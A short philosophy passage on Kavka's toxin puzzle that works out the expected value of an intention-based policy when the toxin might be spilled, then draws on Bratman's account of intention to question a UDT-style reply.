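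Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone in the nightclub will spill your toxin, and the scanner still detects a genuine intention to drink. The policy of trying to drink only if you find the money is then worth 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − 0.7 × $10,000) = $983,070, which is $2,970 more than if you were sure to succeed. A higher chance of a spill would make the policy worth even more, until your state of mind no longer counted as an intention. We still need an account of intention to locate that point and so find the best policy.

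Bratman's account, on which van Hees and Roy draw, suggests that the reply may also get the order of explanation wrong. He holds that a rational person who has formed an intention isn't disposed to reconsider it unless something unforeseen happens. The midnight intention would then help cause the drinking by keeping her from asking again whether it is worthwhile. A committed follower of UDT would drink even if she did reconsider, but an ordinary person might drink only because she had formed the intention and didn't reconsider it. Her policy would then depend on her intention, and she would still need some way to form that intention at midnight.
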